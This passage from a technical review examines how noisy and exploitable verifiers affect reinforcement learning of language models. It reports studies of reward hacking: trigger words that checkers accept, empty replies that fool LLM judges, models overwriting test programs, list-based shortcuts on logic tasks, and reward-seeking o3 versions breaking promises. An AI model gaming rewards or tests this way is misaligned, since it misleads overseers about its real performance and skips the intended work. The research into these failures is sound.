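The direction of change matches the sign of J. It is unclear from the experiment whether noisy runs would catch up with more training, since they were still behind when it stopped. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation implies for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that this was partly caused by the training software, which gave no reward to responses over the length limit. This may have pushed J down further as the model got worse and its responses grew longer.

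Of the two settings with J = 0.3, the one with only false negatives scores 1.4 points higher. One reason is the advantage gap, J/σ, which on a task with a 13% pass rate is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. A verifier that rejects 70% of right outputs passes few outputs, but all of them are right, so GRPO amplifies them. When a verifier instead accepts 70% of wrong outputs, most of the outputs that pass on this task are wrong.

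These values assume large groups. With 8 rollouts, many groups under the strict verifier contain no pass and provide no training signal, and the gaps become 0.75 and 0.60, which is consistent with the modest difference in the results. The preference should also reverse as the model improves, because at an 87% pass rate the two verifiers' large-group values swap. Failure verdicts from the verifier with only false positives are then rare but always correct, and GRPO amplifies them, while the verifier with only false negatives mixes correct failure verdicts with many incorrect ones. The finding that false positives do more harm is therefore best supported for tasks that the model usually fails.

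### Errors that a whole group shares

The equation treats each verdict as independent, but one fault can affect every rollout for a task. For example, a wrong answer key makes the verifier reject every right answer to that question. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared shared and independent errors. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 basic Python problems, each with three unit tests, using 16 rollouts per group. They then scored the model on 90 other problems, mostly by the share of tests passed. With correct rewards, the score rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.900.

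In the main experiment, all test results were inverted for randomly chosen groups of rollouts. The next table gives the loss in peak score, in hundredths, compared with correct rewards.

| Groups inverted | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in peak score | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 30.1 |

With up to 20% random error, the losses are no larger than the variation between runs, though the intervals are also consistent with losses of 2 or 3 points. At 50%, the test results contain no information, yet the model still improved on its starting score, likely because the researchers left unchanged a small penalty for answers without a code block.

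Errors on individual rollouts lowered scores more, even at the same error rate. Inverting 10% of rollouts, or 10% of single test results, reduced them by 3.0 to 4.6 points for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In GRPO, inverting every verdict in a group reverses the sign of each advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the correct one, or 80% of it at f = 0.1. Independent errors on individual rollouts also distort the comparisons within a group. When all 16 rollouts in a group are right, a correct verifier gives each an advantage of zero, and inverting the whole group leaves them at zero. With independent errors at a 10% rate, about four in five such groups contain at least one false failure. If there is exactly one, that rollout gets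 an advantage of −3.87. As the model improves, more groups are entirely correct, so more of the training signal comes from these errors.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, but this experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse. Because errors are shared by a whole group, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the formatting penalty.

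Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training tolerated even more random error in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and inverted the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of them. With rewards inverted for 40% of the problems, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed when the share reached 50%. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of the group's average.

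At 40% inversions J is only 0.2, so such a small loss within 150 steps is surprising. Another experiment in the paper suggests an explanation. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the reasoning grew so long that the model ran out of space before giving a final answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right. The model could already solve the problems and only needed to adopt a suitable way of working through them. So the 72.02% is weak evidence that training can teach a model something new when the reward is wrong 40% of the time.

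Training tolerated less noise when the noise came from learned reward models. On open-ended questions, a model trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4% against one trained with a 75% accurate reward model, but about 25% against one trained with a 65% accurate reward model. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that varied less, so its lower accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

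### Why the measured losses differ so much

El Mansouri and colleagues found that final accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points when they flipped the verdicts on individual answers to mathematics problems during training. They trained small models for 10 epochs (passes through the data), using a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives final accuracy in percent, scored with correct verdicts. GSM8K is the set of school problems from Hu and Tang's experiments, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

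| | J = 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest loss in accuracy, at J = 0.3, and Llama-3.2-1B had the largest, at J = 0.1, where its accuracy was 35.0%. All runs used one fixed random seed, and Llama-3.2-3B did better with more noise, so differences of a point or two mean little, but losses of 10 or 20 points need an explanation other than chance.

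When the training budget is fixed, a noisy verifier that only slows learning also lowers the final score. For the earlier task, which the model solves in one attempt out of eight, Rad and colleagues' equation gives a success rate of only 24% with the example verifier by the time a run with a perfect verifier reaches 50%. A developer who stops both runs there will measure a loss of 26 points, although the noisy run would reach 50% with about twice the training.

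A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Training stops moving when the reward's pull balances the penalty's pull towards the starting model, and a noisy reward pulls less. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for GRPO puts the balance where

log-odds of success = starting log-odds + J/(βσ)

with β the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, the example verifier would bring the model from one success in eight to about 66%, while a perfect verifier would bring it close to 100%. But β was 0.01 in the experiments. For the variant of GRPO used there, the added term is J/β, so even J = 0.1 would multiply the odds of success by more than 20,000. The formula treats every task separately and assumes ideal updates. Even so, it suggests that a penalty this weak contributed little to the losses.

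The lack of clipping in El Mansouri and colleagues' main runs probably mattered more. Clipping, a standard part of PPO and GRPO, limits how far a single batch of rollouts can change an output's probability, often to about 20%. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-1B and 50 training steps, restoring standard clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. The test had no run with correct rewards, so clipping might have produced some of this gain without noise too. The Rad, Plesner and Lv teams all used algorithms with clipping and no KL penalty.

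Tolerance for noise also depends on the model, in ways no one can yet predict. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly in Lv and colleagues' experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that it collapsed with 30% of questions inverted, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues conclude that tolerance depends on strong reasoning ability before training. Yet at J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points. A small loss can mean that the model would have gained little even from correct rewards.

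### Random rewards that seemed to work

A reward that ignores the output has a J of 0, so the equation predicts no progress. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

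The survey reports three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** Clipping does not affect likely and unlikely outputs equally, so random pushes need not cancel out. They could strengthen habits that the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
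- **Model strength.** Another group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a training signal. It also finds gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that strong models can benefit whatever their origin.

The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Contamination explains the missing gains on AIME 2025 better than it explains the gains in other model families. More than one explanation can be true. If a model has memorised a benchmark, any training that makes it more consistent may raise its score, even if the reward is unrelated to correctness.

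Data meant to contain only wrong answers can also include correct ones. Earlier work had reported that training only on wrong answers lowered test accuracy by just 5% compared with clean data. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) found that many of those answers were right. When wrong answers were selected more strictly, test accuracy fell by over 9%.

These problems weaken much of the evidence for tolerance to noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and mathematics is the most common subject. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding comparison runs that use random rewards or reward only format, using more than one model family, and testing on problems published after the model's training data ends. If the model improves as much with random rewards as with the real verifier, the evaluation gives no evidence that it learned anything from the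 verifier.

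## Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

The rates of random errors stay the same throughout training, so a developer needs to measure Youden's index (J) only once. The rates of systematic errors can change. Suppose a verifier's only error is accepting any output that contains a certain word, and 2% of an agent's wrong outputs contain it. If the agent solves 20% of tasks, its measured success rate will be 21.6%, and J is 0.98. But when the verifier is used as a training reward, a wrong output containing the word gets the same reward as a right answer. If the agent learns to use the word every time, the verifier accepts everything and J falls to 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

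### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors of this kind into an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could compare the flawed reward with an oracle reward at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. They chose a difficulty at which both models started with a success rate of roughly 20% and reached about 90% when trained with a correct checker.

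Each run used a checker with a different fault. Some checkers made random errors. Others rejected right answers written in a particular format, accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, or accepted any output containing a chosen word.

The runs had four outcomes. In ideal training, the checker makes essentially no errors. In delayed training, the oracle reward rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, the reward rises and then stalls well below the ideal level. In a collapse, the reward eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing. The table shows how the trained models did on 500 new questions, scored correctly. Each cell gives the success rate for a single attempt (pass@1), then the share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16).

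| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 / 86.2 | 16.2 / 75.8 |
| Correct | 85.6 / 91.0 | 93.5 / 96.2 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 / 89.2 | 87.4 / 92.8 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 / 89.4 | 80.0 / 87.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 / 88.8 | 93.0 / 95.2 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 / 87.4 | 54.3 / 70.4 |
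| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 / 90.0 | 54.3 / 82.6 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 21.2 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random cost Qwen 3.4 points. Accepting only those that contained "python" cost it 85 points.

The plateaus happened because the reward stopped distinguishing between outputs. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every rollout in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. The Qwen model rewarded for "Certainly" could still solve 90% of questions within 16 attempts, nearly as many as the model trained with a correct checker. It had kept the ability, but the reward did not train it to use that ability reliably. Even its score of 64.3% overstates what training achieved, because the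 starting model scored 53.3% when the researchers only made its sampling less random.

The two words led to different results because each came with a different way of answering. A model that used "Certainly" opened its answer with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", the model wrote a short program and made up the program's output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one invented output was −033.054. Training therefore reinforced a method that almost always failed.

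The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all these runs used one kind of arithmetic problem, and real verifiers may have several interacting faults.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure whether the behaviour that comes with a trigger helps or hurts by its conditional advantage. They sample outputs from the starting model and calculate each output's advantage using the oracle reward. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is the average over the outputs that contain it:

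C(t) = mean oracle advantage of the outputs containing t

It is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than other outputs. For a single question with a success rate p, and a success rate a among outputs with the trigger, a large group gives

C = (a − p)/√(p(1 − p))

When p is 20%, a trigger whose outputs are right 30% of the time has a conditional advantage of +0.25, and one whose outputs are right 10% of the time has a conditional advantage of −0.25.

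The researchers then tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, training one OLMo model for each. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs, and about half had a positive conditional advantage. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
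| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model trained on "reason step by", for example, kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, even when they were rare, because they became more common along with correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage were harmless. For example, "let me verify" disappeared from the model's outputs as it learned to solve the sums.

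In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi write that the damage follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues plot the two factors separately, and a simple product does not fit their examples. The product is only about twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify", yet one run collapsed and the other did almost as well as training with a correct checker.

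The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule that suggests why a small difference in frequency can matter so much. Under GRPO, each batch raises the logarithm of a behaviour's weight in proportion to the behaviour's frequency times its average advantage, calculated from the training reward rather than the oracle. A wrong output with the trigger earns the same reward as a right one, so both have the same average advantage and the more common one grows faster.

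Suppose 10% of a model's outputs on a question are right, some of the wrong ones contain a trigger that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier rejects the other wrong ones. Following the rule until the verifier accepts 95% of outputs gives these results.

| Wrong outputs with the trigger at the start | 5% | 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs at a 95% pass rate | 86% | 19% |
| Wrong outputs with the trigger at a 95% pass rate | 9% | 76% |

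The reward rises to 95% in both runs, but only the first model has learned the task. In the second run, the share of correct outputs peaks at about 23%, then falls below its starting level by the time the pass rate reaches 99.5%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also derives mathematical conditions under which training raises the verifier's reward but makes the model less correct.

The calculation covers only one question. In practice, a trigger that works on every question is reinforced by all of them, so it may win from a lower starting frequency than the calculation suggests. The experiments do not show how low, because no phrase in the comparison started below 5%.

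### Why a lower error rate can do more harm

The checker accepted approximate answers with errors in either direction. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting errors in only one direction. This halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, which lowered its initial false positive rate, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that a one-sided tolerance consistently rewards errors in the same direction, whereas a two-sided tolerance keeps the right answer in the middle of the rewarded range.

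How reliably a trigger works matters too. When the checker accepted only 80% of the wrong outputs containing "python", training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen run began to collapse and then recovered after about step 100. When the checker accepted 50% of them, neither model exploited the error, and training was close to ideal.

Gupta and Joshi say the 50% trigger was harmless because its conditional advantage was low. But conditional advantage depends only on the oracle's verdicts, so changing how often the checker accepts the trigger cannot affect it. More likely, the trigger was harmless because a wrong output containing "python" received an average reward of only 0.5, so ordinary attempts received more once they succeeded more than half the time. If the trigger always works, ordinary attempts can never receive a higher average reward, however good the model becomes.

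The same fault can also be harmless for one model and disastrous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were correct. But it reached a much lower plateau with "Certainly" than the base models did. It also collapsed with most of the tolerances for approximate answers, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

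Some errors are hard for a policy to learn to trigger. When the checker accepted any output within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3, and training was only slower. The damage was greatest for lengths around 300, which was also the average output length of models trained with a correct checker. A developer therefore needs to know which outputs a checker wrongly accepts and how easily the policy being trained can produce them, and an average error rate shows neither.

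### Why false negatives mostly cost time

A systematic false negative can train the model to avoid whatever triggers it, but the model must still answer correctly to earn a reward. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as with a correct checker. The opposite rule, which rejected correct answers without that format, also did Qwen little harm, but OLMo ended 9 points lower.

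Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but then Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fill its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Once their correct answers earned rewards, both models improved at arithmetic.

A model cannot avoid a false negative that covers a whole subject. If the checker rejects every answer to geometry questions, for example, the model learns nothing from those questions. Ordinary false negatives also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a rule-based checker rejected many right answers because of their wording or notation. Training with that checker ended at 51.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% when a second model restored the wrongly rejected answers.

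False negatives can also change which false positives a model finds. When a checker rejected answers in English and accepted answers containing "Certainly", OLMo collapsed completely, but Qwen was only delayed, because its Chinese answers did not contain the word.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Verifiers in ordinary use have similar faults that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that collapsed while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, provided the reward by comparing each answer with a reference answer and replying yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its outputs were the same short phrase with no content, and most of the rest were similar. The judge marked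 about 90% of these outputs correct.

This judge would have passed an ordinary check. On 500 answers that five of the researchers had marked, its agreement with them was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But those answers came from a model trying to solve the problems, so they would have revealed little about how the judge treats empty replies. The researchers therefore tested several judges on ten kinds of empty reply to questions from five datasets.

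| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The larger of the two Qwen judges agreed with people more often, so it would be chosen on that measure, even though it accepted five times as many empty replies as the smaller one. Asking the judges to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the larger model's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

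Zhao and colleagues largely removed this fault. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer answers and labelled as wrong. It accepted 0.1% of the empty replies, and its agreement with people was 0.90. They did not test whether a policy trained against the new judge would learn to trigger a different fault.

Chance can determine whether a policy finds such a fault. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a model was trained on mathematics against a yes-or-no judge, using ten random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and were stuck within about 170 steps.

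### A logic checker that accepts lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports an exploitable error in a checker that uses no language model. The task gives a model descriptions of several trains, labelled eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains without finding any general rule.

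A stricter checker renames the trains before testing the answer. A list of the old names then fails, while a real rule still works because it refers to features such as colour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. In the run trained with the lenient checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the checker, so this is good evidence that the lenient checker caused the behaviour, although there was only one run of each kind.

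The researchers also gave 1,000 of these tasks to models that others had trained. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule in 3% of cases, but another 74% of its answers passed only the lenient checker. GPT-5 found a valid rule in 50% of cases and used such a shortcut only once. Under the lenient checker, the weaker model would therefore have scored 77% and the stronger one 50%. An error that training can exploit may thus distort one model's evaluation badly while barely affecting another's.

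Shortcuts became more common with more reasoning. GPT-5 mini used none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models that had not been trained with verifiers used no shortcuts. This comparison between models is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with verifiers also used no shortcuts. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, used 13, compared with none for its predecessor, which had less of this training.

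### How "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy, or sometimes don't affect it. For instance, weak tests for a set of short Python problems inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems.

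This distinction explains why some researchers call an imperfect verifier good enough while others call noisy data destructive. The first view comes mainly from Plesner and colleagues and from Lv and colleagues, who inverted rewards at random. In the study that found noisy data destructive, the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

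Wrong answers in the key do more damage when they come from the model itself than when they are arbitrary, because the model often repeats its own mistakes. If the key lists 17 and the model never answers 17, the question produces no reward and no learning, but if 17 is the model's usual mistake, training reinforces it. Unlike a trigger word, though, a mistake on one question does not give the model a way to earn rewards on other questions, which may be why the loss was gradual.

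Whether a policy finds an exploit also depends on its habits. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, models could overwrite the program that tested their code. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to overwrite it, and their true performance stalled. In another part of the experiment, six models first learned from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained this cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, then began cheating within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all, even after seeing the examples.

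The survey's evidence for its main finding is stronger for small models on mathematics than for agents. That evidence relies heavily on Qwen models and includes few models above 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects across studies but not the size, and they found no studies that trained agents against flawed verifiers of long, multi-step work. Audits have found exploitable faults in such verifiers, but they don't show how quickly an agent in training would find them.

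### What a model may learn beyond the task

Training can make a behaviour more common even if the reward never refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, with reward in place of reproductive success. The equation relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became less common, although the reward depended only on the quality of the action. The phrase "Add the first" spread similarly in the arithmetic experiments, helped by both its association with right answers and the reward for the phrase itself.

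Developers may be able to predict some of these changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes forecasts made before reinforcement learning began, based on how common each behaviour was and how much reward it brought. These were more accurate than forecasts based on frequency alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find which pressures promote misaligned traits so that developers can change the training.

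One such trait is reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A trigger word helps only with verifiers that happen to accept it, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in any environment. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, therefore suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even an accurate verifier cannot remove the trait, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

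To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise they had made.

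The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on how the documents described the grader. On 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers.

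Learning to exploit flawed tests may strengthen this trait. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Reversing the documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86 points.

It is unclear how general these results are. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them with Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after training with verifiers, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning with a verifier therefore does not always make a model more reward-seeking.

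## Checking a reward function against the goal before training

A developer can find many faults in a reward function before training, using only paper and a fixed set of outputs. The developer first lists the qualities that the goal includes but the score leaves out, then tests how the score ranks the outputs. If a trusted reference reward exists, the developer also compares the whole reward function with it. These checks need few resources compared with a training run, but they can't reliably predict the result of training, which also depends on the starting policy and the training algorithm.

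### Qualities that the score leaves out

Unit tests check whether a patch works, but the designer usually also wants it to be readable and secure. Leaving these qualities out of an evaluation makes the score incomplete. If the score is then used as a training target, the omission can also make patches less readable and less secure, because effort spent on these qualities doesn't raise the score.

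Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. One possible path is:

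| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but true utility ends below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the score omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could still give up a little of an omitted attribute to gain more of a scored one. The proof assumes that every attribute uses scarce resources, that the score rises with each attribute it includes, and that the agent optimises until the score cannot rise further.

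They also prove that utility can fall below any level, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays above a fixed level. The second assumption rules out cases where unlimited revenue makes up for a ruined community. In the example, the floor of zero limits the loss.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion from a model of effort. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent acts as if each quality had the weight

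effective weight = λ × weight in the score + (1 − λ) × true weight

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives its behaviour. An omitted quality has no weight in the score, so only the second term remains. Wang and Huang prove that omitted qualities then get less effort than they should.

The size of the loss depends on λ. Suppose correctness, readability and security matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score measures only correctness, with the right weight. Total quality is highest when the agent spends a third of its effort on each. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 67% on correctness, and total quality is 6% below that maximum. With λ = 0.9, it spends 98% on correctness, and total quality is 31% below. These losses are relative to the best use of the same effort, so unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, they do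 not imply that the agent ends up worse than it started.

Real qualities can improve together, which is an objection to both models. An agent that reasons more carefully may write patches that are both more correct and more secure. Wang and Huang accept that an omitted quality can benefit from effort spent on a related one, but argue that some underinvestment remains unless the two are perfectly correlated. The omitted quality may still improve in absolute terms. With λ = 0.5, readability gets half its ideal share of effort. If training more than doubles what the agent can achieve with its effort, readability will still be better than the ideal share would have made it before training. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, all four attributes can rise until the agent runs out of spare capacity. Omissions are therefore most dangerous late in training, when the easy improvements are gone.

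Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. They reject the objection that a single check of the final result covers every interaction, on the grounds that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But in their own model, a single score that added up all the qualities with the correct weights would cause no distortion. Their proof requires that some qualities have no effect on the score, however many numbers the evaluation produces.

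A developer can test whether a reward function omits qualities that matter. The developer lists the qualities, asks experts how much each one matters, then takes a set of good outputs and makes copies that are worse in one respect, such as a patch with a security hole. If the copies score the same as the originals, the reward function omits that quality. If the scores differ, the size of the difference shows how much weight the quality has.

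Wang and Huang divide each quality's effective weight by its true weight to get a distortion index, and treat an index above 1 as a sign of overinvestment. That threshold is unreliable. In the example with λ = 0.5, correctness gets twice its ideal share of effort even though its index is 1, because the other two qualities have an index of 0.5. The developer should compare the indices with each other and monitor the qualities with the highest and lowest values.

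### Why ranking accuracy is a weak guide

Ranking accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward puts in the same order as the true goal. It is the usual measure for reward models, and developers can calculate it from human preferences without knowing anyone's exact reward. But it ignores the size of the gaps between rewards and counts every wrongly ordered pair equally.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the gaps between rewards matter. Reward variance is the variance of the reward over the outputs that a policy produces for one prompt. If it is low, likely outputs get nearly the same reward, and training has little signal to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, for both the proxy and the true reward, grows at least as fast as 1/variance^(1/3).

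A policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward if the outputs it is likely to produce all get nearly the same score. It can learn quickly from a reward that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly, provided one good output scores far above all the others. The same reward may also separate one policy's outputs well and another's badly, so no reward is best for every policy.

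Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of six reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true goal. Five were trained on preference data that differed in the share of prompts with answers written by the policy itself, from 0% to 100%. The sixth ranked every pair of answers as ArmoRM did, but with smaller gaps between the scores. The table gives each measure's correlation with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

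| Measured before training | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. With only six reward models, the one the researchers built to be accurate but slow has a large influence on the correlations. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own outputs rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. Some proxies at first raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did, but their gains levelled off sooner. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but the true reward did not benefit as much because the model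 was inaccurate.

GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so shrinking all the gaps between rewards by the same factor does not change the advantages. Uneven gaps still matter, because if one terrible answer gets an extremely low reward, the differences between the other answers' advantages almost disappear.

### Benchmark scores and trained results

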